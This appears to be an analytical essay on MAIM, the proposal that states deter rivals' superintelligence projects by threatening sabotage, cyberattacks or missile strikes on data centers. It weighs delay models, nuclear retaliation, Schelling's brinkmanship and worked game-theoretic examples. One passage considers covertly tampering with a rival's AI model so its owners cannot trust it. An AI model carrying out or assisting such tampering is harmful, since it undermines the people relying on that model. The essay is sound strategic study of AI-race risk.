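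How much larger the threat must be depends on what leaders believe. Those who share the CNAS report's doubts about automatic dominance might give way to sabotage alone, or to sabotage and sanctions, but they would also have less reason to sabotage anyone else. The belief that AI would bring dominance makes a state willing to attack a rival's project, but it also makes the rival willing to endure the attack. This is a real problem for MAIM, although a state can be more willing to sabotage than to race. A government content with its position might fear domination by others much more than it wanted to dominate them. Abecassis doubts that either the United States or China is content. China intends to match or surpass the United States in science and technology, and some Americans see AI as a means of defending Western values against China.

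He also gives the best counterargument to his own case, which is that governments are often averse to risk. A leader who expected to lose an enormous investment, or to start a conflict, might hold back even if a calculation like the one above favored racing. But he adds that fear of coming second could lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse. Because private companies build the systems, a government might also think stopping them is riskier than letting them continue. He concludes that uncertainty could push leaders either way, which is reasonable but makes his sixth condition less decisive than it first looks.

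### Demanding inspections

Under the proposal, states that cannot see rival projects clearly could use the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections, and so would not have to rely on espionage alone. Abecassis finds this circular. The threat is to attack a project that crosses the red line, but a state cannot tell whether any project has crossed it without inspections. It therefore needs inspections to make the threat that would get it inspections.

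He argues that the solution is to threaten something other than the suspected project, such as AI projects that are not themselves dangerous or assets unrelated to AI. He calls such coercion seemingly unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. The threatening state would also have to examine closely whatever it was allowed to see, because a government that grants access under threat has good reason to hide things.

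The circularity is less severe for the largest data centers, because a rival can find them easily and only the work inside is hidden. The rival could announce that it will treat any very large site that refuses inspection as a violation. Refusal would then be the red line, and the threat would still be against AI hardware. Abecassis's argument holds for small or hidden projects. The policy would also put innocent commercial sites at risk if they refused inspection, though not the people who live near them.

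### How long a delay

A quantitative model gives rough estimates of how far physical attacks on AI computing power would set back American or Chinese progress toward superintelligence. Both critics and defenders of MAIM commented on the work.

The model starts with the amount of "effective" computing that a developer would need to reach a given level of AI. Effective computing counts better methods as well as more machines. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, the same processors provide twice as much effective computing. The model projects each country's hardware from a published forecast and data on existing sites, and estimates how fast methods improve from software forecasts by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It then removes part of a country's hardware and calculates how much later that country would reach the target. The runs differ in how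 much hardware is lost, whether the attack is a single event or a continuing campaign, and how the victim reorganizes afterward.

The estimated delays are very roughly one to five years. No scenario gave a delay of more than three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. Even a single attack that destroyed 90 percent of a country's computing power caused surprisingly little delay, because the country was adding more capacity each year than the year before. Longer delays required broader or continuing attacks, which a government could hardly present as limited.

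The victim can also recover part of the loss by pooling its remaining computing power. In the model, the victim's government gives nine tenths of it to the leading AI company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a middle-sized attack. A smaller attack can help the project it was meant to slow, because the leading company can end up with more computing power for research than it would have had without the attack.

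Two of the findings affect how credible the threat of attack is. Attacks are most effective when AI is still immature, which is also when there is least evidence to justify them. The author also thinks a Chinese attack on American computing power would be almost infeasible, and that an American counterattack would leave China even further behind. If that is right, the fourth rung is not mutual, because only the United States could carry out the threat. That might restrain China, but not the United States.

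The author concludes that states could not maintain a permanent stalemate by attacking computing power alone. They would have to threaten other things as well, or make a lower rung more effective. That is close to Abecassis's position, but it leaves open the possibility, which Abecassis thinks unlikely, that cyberattacks or the prospect of economic collapse might be enough to stop governments from automating AI research. The author thinks nobody knows whether they would be.

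Several of the model's assumptions look sound. One is that computing power will remain concentrated in a few very large sites, which fits the 2026 estimates for the Indiana and Texas data centers. Because those two sites serve competing companies, a government could gain a good deal by pooling their hardware. The model also puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 14 percent, falling to 9 percent by the time of an attack. This is broadly in line with Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which puts the American advantage at about ten to one.

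The same post equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a country that lost 90 percent of its hardware and never replaced it would fall back by one to two years, so the model's range is at least plausible. The software forecasts are harder to check. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence recursion about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Attacks would cause longer delays than the model predicts if hardware limits progress more than that, but the delays would shrink if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that progress will eventually stop requiring large data centers.

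The model's most important assumption is a political one, that the victim carries on with its original plans whatever the cost. The author concedes that investors and insurers would dislike paying for buildings that a foreign power might bomb, and that the government might have to pay instead. Counting processors cannot show whether it would. The model measures the delay only for a state that has already decided not to stop, so it cannot show how many states would do so.

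Full denial would take far more than an attack on existing hardware. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause under which the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centers in response to cheating. Forethought, in a largely sympathetic critique, points out that the enforcer would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and then the automated industry that could rebuild them, which would wreck most of the physical economy. The critique's author doubts that a government would do this, especially since the cheater could copy its models elsewhere first and keep its lead. An attack on that scale would still be denial by Snyder's definition, but people living through it would struggle to distinguish it from punishment.

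### Is delay enough?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is meant to delay destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, and does not have to stop superintelligence for good. Delaney similarly counts a six-month delay as success. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then act, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The combined chance is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that even a modest delay is far from assured.

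A delay that affects only one side matters more than Abecassis allows. The goal of the race is a wide lead, and if the American lead is one or two years, Chinese sabotage that caused an equal delay could erase it without stopping American work. If the United States retaliated, however, both projects would slow down and their order might not change. *Against racing to AGI* treats this reciprocal slowdown as an advantage of deterrence, because it prevents a race. The slowdown gives both countries more time for safety research and negotiation, but it gives neither a strong reason to stop.

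How a state causes the delay also affects how useful the extra time is. According to the paper that presents the strike model, years gained through missile strikes would be poor ones for diplomacy or safety research, since the victim would move its work into fortified sites under military control. Cyberattacks would probably damage relations less, but their effect may not last, because each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair. A state that relied on delay would need new ways to cause it, and if those ran out, it would face the choice Abecassis describes between giving up and making a larger threat.

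Hendrycks and Khoja count the expense of protection in MAIM's favor, and it would matter in a close race because it slows the racing state. But protection also makes sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which it calls dangerously unstable. MAIM would then lose the rungs on which it is safest. MAIM also calls for states to leave their data centers unfortified, which a state determined to race is the least likely to do.

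Delaney replies that a rival might tamper with a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave its owners unable to trust it with anything important. That would make the AI less valuable rather than delay it, because a military that doubted its own AI could not easily use it to gain dominance. The threat of such sabotage would not need to be backed by a threat of wider war. The sabotage might still fail if developers could check their models or train a clean one, and it would backfire badly if a frightened government used the suspect model anyway.

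The strongest reply to Abecassis and the RAND authors is Hendrycks and Khoja's suggestion of aiming the threats at the riskiest methods. If rivals reserve sabotage for an intelligence recursion and leave other AI work alone, a state can comply without losing its program. The equal-cost argument then no longer applies, and a delay of a year or two may be enough to make a slower method the better choice. This is the clearest case in which sabotage could deter by itself. But the threatening state has to be able to tell which method its rival is using, which is the part of AI development hardest to observe from outside. A government that fears sabotage may also switch to the methods its rivals are least likely to notice, which need not be any safer.

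## The case that fear of nuclear retaliation undercuts strikes on data centers

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, consider the risk of retaliation the biggest problem with MAIM's threats to attack data centers. They assume for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and that China wants to stop it. If China disabled an American training site, the United States might respond with a far worse attack. Fear of that response might keep China from ever attacking, and if American leaders knew this, they could ignore China's warnings and keep building.

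Abecassis doubted that sabotage would hurt a racing state enough to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney share some of that doubt, and think it makes an attack easier to deter, since a government has less reason to risk nuclear war for an attack that may not work. To attack, China would have to know that it was about to be dominated and be willing to risk war to prevent it. Its leaders would be weighing a forecast about a technology that nobody has built against an American arsenal that already exists, and might therefore prefer to risk American superintelligence.

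### What nuclear policy covers

Wildeford and Delaney's main evidence is the Pentagon's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, a public statement of what American nuclear weapons are for. They say the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. The declaration itself does not mention cyberattacks. It limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances," which "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Such attacks include, among others, those on civilian populations or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces or their command or warning systems.

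Journalists at the time read the passage much as Wildeford and Delaney do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* gave a debilitating cyberattack as an example of an attack that might bring a nuclear response. According to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018), a Military.com news report, the Pentagon appeared to have widened the circumstances for first use. Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defense secretary, said the text clarified a long-standing policy and called the clarification stabilizing.

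Their reading is fair, but the passage protects data centers less firmly than they imply. Data centers are infrastructure, and a missile attack that destroyed several could plausibly count as significant. A cyberattack that ruined one company's training run and hurt nobody probably would not. The Pentagon said it would keep "some ambiguity" about what might lead to a nuclear response. China therefore cannot know whether bombing a data center would lead to one, but it has fairly good reason to think that covert sabotage would not.

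The 2018 text is also out of date. The Biden administration replaced it in 2022 with a review that kept the phrase "extreme circumstances" and still allowed for a nuclear response to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks, but dropped the 2018 examples. In 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has been reviewing guidance on how the United States would use nuclear weapons. According to Newsbomb's Greek summary of *Washington Times* reporting, he wants to give the president more options for using short-range nuclear weapons in a regional war without setting off a global one. Official policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons has not changed.

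The review could make American retaliation more credible. Few people would expect the United States to destroy Chinese cities over a data center, and a smaller nuclear response is somewhat more plausible. But the cases American officials describe are battlefield nuclear attacks by China in a war over Taiwan or by Russia in Ukraine, not attacks on infrastructure. Some members of Congress also worry that the plan would make nuclear use seem less threatening, according to Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian summary of NBC's reporting. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) cites analysts who think limited nuclear options could raise the risk of escalation.

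China has promised since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has never made such a promise. If both governments mean what they say, an American bomb on a Chinese data center would not bring a nuclear response, while a Chinese missile on an American one might, so fear of nuclear retaliation undercuts China's threat more than America's. China's threat is also weaker in the strike model described earlier, in which only the United States could do serious damage with missiles. But China could abandon its promise in wartime, and the Pentagon does not appear to rely on it. The *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* warned that any direct military conflict with China could escalate to nuclear use.

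### Escalation dominance and the stability-instability paradox

Two Cold War ideas help predict how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its data centers. One is escalation dominance, Kahn's term for a marked advantage over some stretch of the escalation ladder. If every further step would leave the weaker side worse off than stopping, that side should stop, or not escalate at all.

Applied to AI, the idea implies that the advantage lies with whichever state would do better one rung higher on the escalation ladder. China might do real damage to American AI companies by cyberattack. But if the United States could then bomb Chinese data centers and China could not do the same in return, China would lose by starting the exchange. A nuclear-armed target might also skip the conventional rungs and threaten nuclear use at once. In 2018 the Pentagon said Russia expected the threat of limited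 nuclear use to end a conventional war on Russian terms, and called that expectation mistaken. The United States would be relying on a similar expectation if it used nuclear threats to protect its data centers.

It is less clear who would dominate the nuclear rungs. Mediafax cites an estimate that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, several times as many as China. But Newsbomb reports that American officials believe China and Russia each have far more low-yield nuclear weapons than the United States. The United States may therefore have the advantage at the top of the ladder but not in the middle. Even at the top, its advantage would matter little if the other side's surviving missiles could still destroy American cities.

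The other idea is the stability-instability paradox, which strategists trace to Snyder's 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". When neither side can start an all-out nuclear war without being destroyed, each may feel safe fighting smaller wars, because it expects the other to hold back too. A stable nuclear balance then makes the lower levels of conflict less stable. Snyder also saw the opposite argument, that a small war between nuclear powers might grow step by step into a large one, and fear of that might deter the small war too.

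If a nuclear stalemate leaves room for smaller attacks, China could bomb an American data center and expect no nuclear response, because Washington would not risk its cities over a data center. MAIM's threats would then be believable almost to the top of the ladder. If the stalemate also deters smaller attacks, China would not bomb a data center, because it would see the attack as the first step toward general war. American officials have worried about the first possibility. The Pentagon wrote in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* that rivals must understand that nuclear threats do not give them freedom to commit non-nuclear aggression, and it suspected North Korea's government of believing otherwise.

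The permissive version seems to fit cyberattacks better, and the forbidding version seems to fit missiles better. A government hit by a cyberattack can respond with one of its own. A commenter on Delaney's essay thinks this makes severe American escalation unlikely, because hawks who wanted a wider conflict would have to win the argument against officials who preferred to step up the hacking already under way.

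According to Delaney, China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. If China launched one, American officials would have to decide how to respond while missiles that might be nuclear were on their way. Delaney also thinks attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

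### Delaney's estimate

Delaney gives MAIM a 25 percent chance, which he calculated by multiplying the probabilities of three premises. The table shows what he thinks each premise rests on.

| Premise | Probability | Main support | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless | About 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and Chinese spies would probably see it coming | Even superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese warhead, and many influential people in China doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence |
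| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China could not trust American promises once nobody was able to enforce them | China would fear retaliation, and might hope to catch up by copying or stealing |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and China might agree to slow down too | Hawks might prevail, and the attacks might do too little damage |

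Delaney describes the three premises as largely independent, but multiplying their probabilities is valid even if they aren't, provided that each later probability assumes the earlier events have happened. That condition is hard to meet here because the last two premises affect each other. As he notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. So if China does attack, it has probably concluded that the United States will back down, and unless it has misjudged, the United States is more likely to back down than it seemed before the attack.

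An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose China fears becoming powerless, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down, and China can tell whether it would. China attacks with 80 percent probability if the United States would back down and 30 percent if it would not. The overall chance of an attack is then 60 percent, the same as Delaney's figure, but the United States backs down in four fifths of those attacks. Including the 70 percent chance that China has this fear in the first place, the chance that China attacks and the United States backs down is about 34 percent rather than 25. If China read American intentions badly, the difference would shrink or disappear.

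American leaders would also anticipate China's choice. Delaney points out that if they expected China to attack and expected to give in afterward, their best policy might be not to race openly. MAIM would then have worked without any attack, but the calculation would count this as a failure because China never took the action that the second premise requires. The 25 percent figure also covers the United States backing down, not just delay. The second premise already includes a delay of at least six months, so the first two figures give a 42 percent chance of that delay, whether or not the United States backs down afterward.

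The estimate is sensitive to these probabilities, since adding ten percentage points to each gives 39 percent and subtracting ten gives 15. The reader who expected retaliation by hacking was more confident than Delaney and put the chance of a low-level MAIM contest at about 60 percent. That reader thought China was 95 percent likely to use milder sabotage but only 20 percent likely to resort to direct strikes. Another commenter doubted that Chinese leaders would ever be sure enough of the threat to start a war over it. These are guesses, but they suggest that milder sabotage would be much harder to deter than missile strikes. Wildeford and Delaney draw less of a distinction, since they think even a cyberattack could risk nuclear war, though a missile strike would probably be worse.

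### Protecting machines by threatening people

If nuclear weapons do protect American data centers, then the United States, as the racing state, is already holding Chinese civilians hostage by threatening intolerable harm to their society. Abecassis worried that the state trying to stop the race would have to make larger threats, but here the larger threat comes from the state that wants to continue it. An agreement limiting China to conventional strikes would not remove this threat, because it would not limit how the United States could respond.

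Moving data centers away from cities would not remove the fear of nuclear retaliation. Delaney recommends remote sites to supporters of MAIM because attacks on them would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. That would help people near the sites, but if the target still retaliated with nuclear weapons, it would kill people in the attacker's country.

The United States could threaten nuclear retaliation without threatening to destroy cities. The Pentagon wrote in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* that any nuclear operations would follow the law of armed conflict and limit harm to civilians as far as American objectives allowed. A small nuclear strike on a military base could punish China without requiring its civilians to suffer. But such a strike would frighten Chinese leaders largely because a bigger one might follow, much as McNamara's plan to spare Soviet cities depended on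 the ability to destroy them later.

### Committing to retaliate in advance

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could make this protection explicit by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. It would also harden its AI projects and make it hard for rivals to tell how advanced they were. They admit that this is risky, but it would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. They do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM would be without close coordination over red lines and escalation ladders. Delaney later listed a credible commitment to severe retaliation among the policies for people who prefer an American race over MAIM. A defender of MAIM who commented on the joint article called this approach "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilizing.

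Announcing such a commitment would not make it credible. Carrying it out would expose American cities to Chinese retaliation over an attack on data centers, so the threat would have the same problem as Schelling's tanks on riot duty. Leaders could publicly stake their reputations on the promise, but China might still expect them to accept the embarrassment of breaking it rather than fight a nuclear war.

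The United States would also need to know whom to punish. A promise of massive retaliation offers little protection against sabotage that nobody can trace or that engineers mistake for an ordinary fault. It would work best against missile strikes, which China already has the most reason to avoid. Its main effect might therefore be to push China toward covert sabotage, the rung that the rest of the ladder is supposed to make sufficient. If both countries made such promises and believed each other, neither would dare attack the other's projects openly, and both could race with less fear of interruption.

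### When the alternative is subjugation

The main reply is that a government may accept a risk of nuclear war now if it thinks the likely alternative is subjugation later. Hendrycks and Khoja write that other states could consider a bid for AI dominance an act of war, since it might let one state escape nuclear deterrence altogether. A government that agreed might attack despite the threat of retaliation.

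Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that defeat by communism was worse than nuclear war, to explain why officials in a racing state might accept some risk of losing control of their own AI rather than let a rival win. The same attitude could lead a threatening state to risk nuclear war by attacking, but it would also make the racing state less likely to back down afterward. If American leaders would rather risk catastrophe than accept second place, the last of Delaney's premises fails, and China's attack leads to the wider war that both sides feared.

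The slogan is also poor evidence of how governments behave. Each superpower regarded the other's victory as a catastrophe, yet they avoided open war with each other for four decades. A commenter on Delaney's essay recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann urged the United States to launch a preventive nuclear attack on Moscow, and that the government did not seriously consider the idea because it was too far from accepted thinking.

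Cold War governments, however, could wait because their own weapons kept them safe. A rival's superintelligence might take that safety away, so much depends on whether Chinese leaders think their arsenal would survive it. Delaney notes that they can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even a very advanced attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If Chinese leaders are confident of that, they have less reason to fear subjugation and little reason to risk nuclear war over a data center. If they are not, they have a strong reason to attack while their own weapons can still discourage an American response. Fear of retaliation would then restrain them least in the situation that most worries MAIM's proponents. But they would have to believe an unverifiable forecast that superintelligence would defeat their arsenal, and do so early enough for an attack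 to make a difference.

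## The case that a shared risk of war is enough without a declared last rung

Wildeford and Delaney treat nuclear retaliation as something an American president would choose, so Chinese leaders would have to guess what the president would do. But an attack on a data center could also lead to a war between nuclear powers that neither government chose. Both the racing state and the attacker would face that danger. If the racing state feared it enough, a rival could stop its AI project without threatening general war, and the MAIM ladder would not need a declared last rung.

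### Schelling's argument

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." He began with the ordinary rule that someone making a threat should say that he will act, not that he may. "May" admits that he still has a choice, and his opponent can guess that he will choose not to act, since carrying out a serious threat usually hurts both sides. The rule has an exception when the threatener does not fully control the outcome, so that even he cannot be sure whether he will end up doing what he threatened.

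The uncertainty comes from accidents, false alarms, panic and misread intentions. All of these become more dangerous in a crisis, when nuclear forces go on alert and each side has more reason to react quickly because the other might strike first. Schelling imagined Soviet leaders noticing that the danger rose whenever they put pressure on other countries. Even if they were certain that the United States would never decide on all-out war over the dispute, they might hold back because war could come anyway. Such a threat can exist without anyone intending it, as a by-product of the precautions both sides take. Getting through one crisis safely does little to discredit the threat, because a crisis can carry a real risk of war and still end peacefully.

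Schelling's example was two people in a rowboat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row. Schelling noted that a government can't raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure the situation is under control.

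Schelling applied the same idea to limited war, which threatens an enemy with direct losses and a greater chance of general war. An attack on an AI project would pose both threats. He listed sabotage in NATO countries among the Soviet actions that were too small to justify massive retaliation. He suggested that the West might answer such actions by deliberately creating a small shared risk of general war, and that the Soviet Union might be trying to intimidate the West in the same way.

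### Decisions or trip wires

On Kahn's ladder, a conflict escalates because someone decides to climb, and a government that would rather lose a data center than a city can always stop. Schelling acknowledged this view of limited war as a series of deliberate decisions, but he also saw limited war as a way of raising the risk of general war. He compared Western forces in Europe to trip wires, each connected to a device that might or might not set off general war. The daily chance of general war rises as the enemy moves from one wire to the next.

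Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper, rather than the usual cliff edge where a person can look down and decide whether to jump. A person on the slope may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him, and neither he nor the people watching can tell exactly how great the risk is.

If MAIM's rungs are trip wires, the last one, "broader hostilities", adds less than it appears to. An overt cyberattack already brings some chance of general war, and a missile strike brings much more. Because both governments have nuclear weapons, that chance exists whether or not the ladder lists the last rung, though listing it might remind a racing state of the danger.

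Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep this danger as small as possible. They write that states should not leave MAIM to chance, and they hope that inspections would confine any conflict to disabling AI programs. Schelling, by contrast, wrote that a state losing a limited war might want to keep the risk of all-out war moderate but above zero, and that making a threat too safe could weaken it. Unless sabotage deters by itself, the safety measures may therefore remove part of what makes the threat work.

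Covert sabotage fits Schelling's method less well than any other rung, because his definition of brinkmanship requires a recognizable risk and the victim may mistake the damage for its own error.

### Powell's models

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into formal models. His 1988 article on brinkmanship treats a crisis as a bargaining game played in turns. Neither state knows the other's resolve, meaning how much risk the other will accept to get its way, so each must decide whether to hold out without knowing if the other is about to give in.

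The balance of military strength plays almost no part in standard models of this kind. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, attributed this to how theorists had set up the models, and added a trade-off that leaders have faced in some real crises. Using more force puts more pressure on an opponent but also makes the conflict more likely to get out of control. His main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

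A state choosing between hacking and missiles would face this trade-off. Powell's result suggests that the attacker would choose a milder attack if it suspected that its rival cared more about keeping the project than it did about stopping it. That would lower the risk of war but make the project more likely to survive.

Powell also doubted that chance matters much when both sides have secure arsenals. In "The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship" (2023), Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott explain his distinction between two models of nuclear strategy. In the risk model, leaders cannot fully control escalation, while in the punishment model they can, and they use limited harm to make an opponent give in. Powell thought the punishment model applied once neither side could gain by striking first, because a rational leader would then have no reason to turn a limited attack into a full-scale war. Chance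 would play a part only through an accident or an irrational act. If he was right, a state that attacked data centers could not rely on fear of general war, and would have to do enough direct damage to change its rival's mind.

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models the accidents themselves. A challenger decides whether to seize something of value, and a defender decides whether to fight for it. Neither would deliberately start a nuclear war over it, but a conventional war between them might end in a nuclear exchange by accident. If p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, the probability of a nuclear exchange is

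n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and α how quickly conventional wars end. Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. If n and α are both 1, the probability of a nuclear exchange is 20 percent when the sides are equal and about 8 percent when the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning.

Schram finds that this risk can make deterrence easier by making war worse for the challenger, or harder by making the defender less willing to fight. In MAIM, the racing state is the challenger and the state threatening sabotage is the defender.

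His emphasis on time fits poorly with a ladder that states are supposed to climb slowly. Trying one rung at a time and waiting for results would prolong the conflict, which might add to the risk that each mild step was meant to avoid. But his model concerns conventional war, and he leaves to later research the cases where a larger first strike brings a greater nuclear risk. A missile attack on data centers might well be such a case.

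### A worked example

A simpler model shows both effects at once. It is invented for illustration, not taken from Powell or Schram, and its numbers are on an arbitrary scale.

Suppose that an AI project will succeed unless a rival attacks it. An attack reduces the project's chance of success by d and leads to general war with probability q. The threatening state would lose L if the project succeeded and W in a general war, and the attack itself would cost it c. Attacking therefore saves it dL on average, and it will attack if

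dL − c > qW

The racing state would gain G from success, and an attack would do it direct damage of K. Its project would still have a 1 − d chance of succeeding after an attack. If it expects an attack, it will give up the project when

(1 − d)G − K < qW

For the threat to work, both conditions must hold. Together they set a lower and an upper limit on the risk of war:

((1 − d)G − K) / W < q < (dL − c) / W

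The lower limit is the smallest risk that would make the racing state stop, and the upper limit is the largest risk that the threatening state will accept. The table uses L = 60, W = 100, c = 2, G = 40 and K = 5.

| Reduction in the project's chance of success (d) | Risk of war needed to deter the racing state | Most risk the threatening state will accept | Can the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
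| 0.1 | above 31% | below 4% | No |
| 0.3 | above 23% | below 16% | No |
| 0.5 | above 15% | below 28% | Yes, if the risk is between 15% and 28% |
| 0.7 | above 7% | below 40% | Yes, if the risk is between 7% and 40% |
| 0.9 | none | below 52% | Yes, even with no risk of war |

When d is 0.5, the racing state expects to gain 20 from its project and lose 5 to damage, for a net gain of 15. A risk of war above 15 percent would outweigh that gain. The attack is worth 28 to the threatening state, so it will accept any risk below 28 percent. When d is 0.9, the racing state expects to gain 4 and lose 5, so it has no reason to continue even if war is impossible.

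Two values of d divide these results. The racing state needs no fear of war once its remaining gain is no larger than the direct damage, so that (1 − d)G = K. This gives

d = 1 − K/G = 1 − 5/40 = 0.875

At the other end, the threat stops working where the lower and upper limits on q meet. Setting (1 − d)G − K equal to dL − c gives

d = (G − K + c) / (G + L) = 37/100 = 0.37

Below 0.37, any risk large enough to stop the racing state is too large for the threatening state to accept. Schelling found the same problem in an abstract game where one player commits to a random choice. If the bad outcome would hurt that player enough, the commitment is not worth making at any probability high enough to influence the other player.

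Above 0.875, the likely loss of the project is enough to deter. An attack might still risk war, but the threat would work without that risk or the exposure of civilians.

Between 0.37 and 0.875, sabotage deters only with help from the risk of general war. The racing state stops partly because its cities might be destroyed, whether or not anyone has listed broader hostilities as the last rung. In this range, MAIM depends on populations being vulnerable, even if every planned attack targets machines.

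Making attacks safer can therefore backfire in the middle range. Suppose d is 0.5 and q is 20 percent. The racing state gives up, nobody attacks, and there is no war. If better communication and remote sites then reduce q to 10 percent, the racing state goes ahead, the threatening state attacks, and the chance of general war is 10 percent. If q fell to 1 percent instead, the attack would still happen, but far fewer people might think the safety measures had been a mistake.

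The estimates of delay discussed earlier do not translate directly into values of d. A two-year setback might ruin a project with a one-year lead but barely affect one with a ten-year lead. The critics' doubts about sabotage suggest that d is often below 0.875 on the lower rungs, though nobody has measured it.

### Changing the assumptions

The more the threatening state fears its rival's success, the easier its threat is to believe. If L is 100 instead of 60, the threat can work whenever d is above about 0.26. If L is 30, d must be above 0.53, so sabotage that cuts the project's chances in half is no longer enough. The racing state does not share this loss, so L does not affect the upper boundary of 0.875, and greater fear does not make the risk of war any less necessary.

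Experts disagree about how large L should be. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or defend itself perfectly against a nuclear attack. If leaders agreed, L would be smaller. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than whether those beliefs are right.

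If both governments expected the winner to dominate the loser, both G and L would be large. With both at 100 and d at 0.5, the racing state would stop only if the risk of war were above 45 percent, and the threatening state would attack only if that risk were below 48 percent. Sabotage alone would be enough only if d were above 0.95. MAIM would depend most heavily on the danger to civilians under the stakes its supporters describe.

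Greater direct damage reduces the risk of war that the threat needs. If K is 20 rather than 5, the threat needs no risk of war once d reaches 0.5. Under Powell's punishment model, with q at zero and d at 0.5, an attack would therefore have to do damage of at least 20 to deter the racing state. Damage on that scale might require attacks on non-AI assets, as Abecassis argued, and so bring back the last rung.

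The size of W does not affect either boundary, because W cancels out where the two limits meet and is multiplied by zero where no risk is needed. It does affect how much risk is required. When W is 1,000 and d is 0.5, the risk must be between 1.5 and 2.8 percent. The threat is still possible, but the acceptable range is only 1.3 percentage points wide.

The cancellation depends on general war being equally bad for both sides. If the threatening state would lose 200 and the racing state 100, the threatening state would accept a risk of no more than 14 percent when d is 0.5, just short of the 15 percent needed to stop its rival. A government that expects to suffer more than its rival in a nuclear war is therefore worse at making this kind of threat. If the losses were reversed, a risk of 7.5 percent would be enough.

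The model also stops after one attack, whereas a real campaign could last for months. Schelling thought that a state trying to make a rival stop something already under way might have to create a continuing risk, and he gave the example of a 1 percent chance of disaster each week. At that rate, the total risk passes 15 percent after 17 weeks and 28 percent after 33. A racing state that feared the total might stop early. But if Abecassis is right that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, the project might be complete before the total risk was large enough to matter. A higher weekly risk would add up faster, but it would also increase the chance that war came before the racing state had time to comply.

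*Threading the Needle* (2025) offers a way to avoid these difficulties. It argues that conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed state if the state making them has an option that would achieve its military goal within its own limits on escalation. Having such an option is one of the paper's two conditions for success. In the model, the option would have a high d and a low q. A cyberattack that reliably ruined a dangerous project would qualify, and a rival that had one would not need to rely on fear of war. Abecassis and MAIM's supporters disagree about whether such an attack exists.

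### The record of nuclear coercion

Several political scientists doubt that nuclear danger helps much in making other governments give in. The most direct evidence comes from *Standoffs*, a chapter by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in their book on nuclear weapons and coercive diplomacy. They examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened to use force unless another changed its behavior or gave something up. Nuclear-armed states were no more successful than others, even when they had a nuclear advantage over the target. Leaders often passed up chances to use their arsenals as leverage, even when holding back could mean political defeat.

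Sechser and Fuhrmann collected explicit threats because they distrusted the crisis databases that other researchers had used. About 85 percent of the cases in one major database contain no coercive threat. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as a success for American coercion, although Iraq rejected the ultimatum to leave Kuwait and the United States had to fight. Counting only explicit threats avoids both problems.

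They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to taking territory or freeing captives, that using them would do the user enormous political damage, and that a state making demands rarely faces a threat to its own survival. They thought leaders would seldom adopt Schelling's solution, because ordering a nuclear alert to frighten an opponent means giving up some control, and leaders prefer to keep it.

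The first of these explanations matters little for MAIM, since a state does not need to capture anything to stop an AI project. The point about survival may help MAIM's supporters. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats can be credible in self-defense, and a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to subjugate it would think it was defending itself. It might accept risks that the leaders in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data would not. But it would have to persuade its rival that it really expected to be subjugated.

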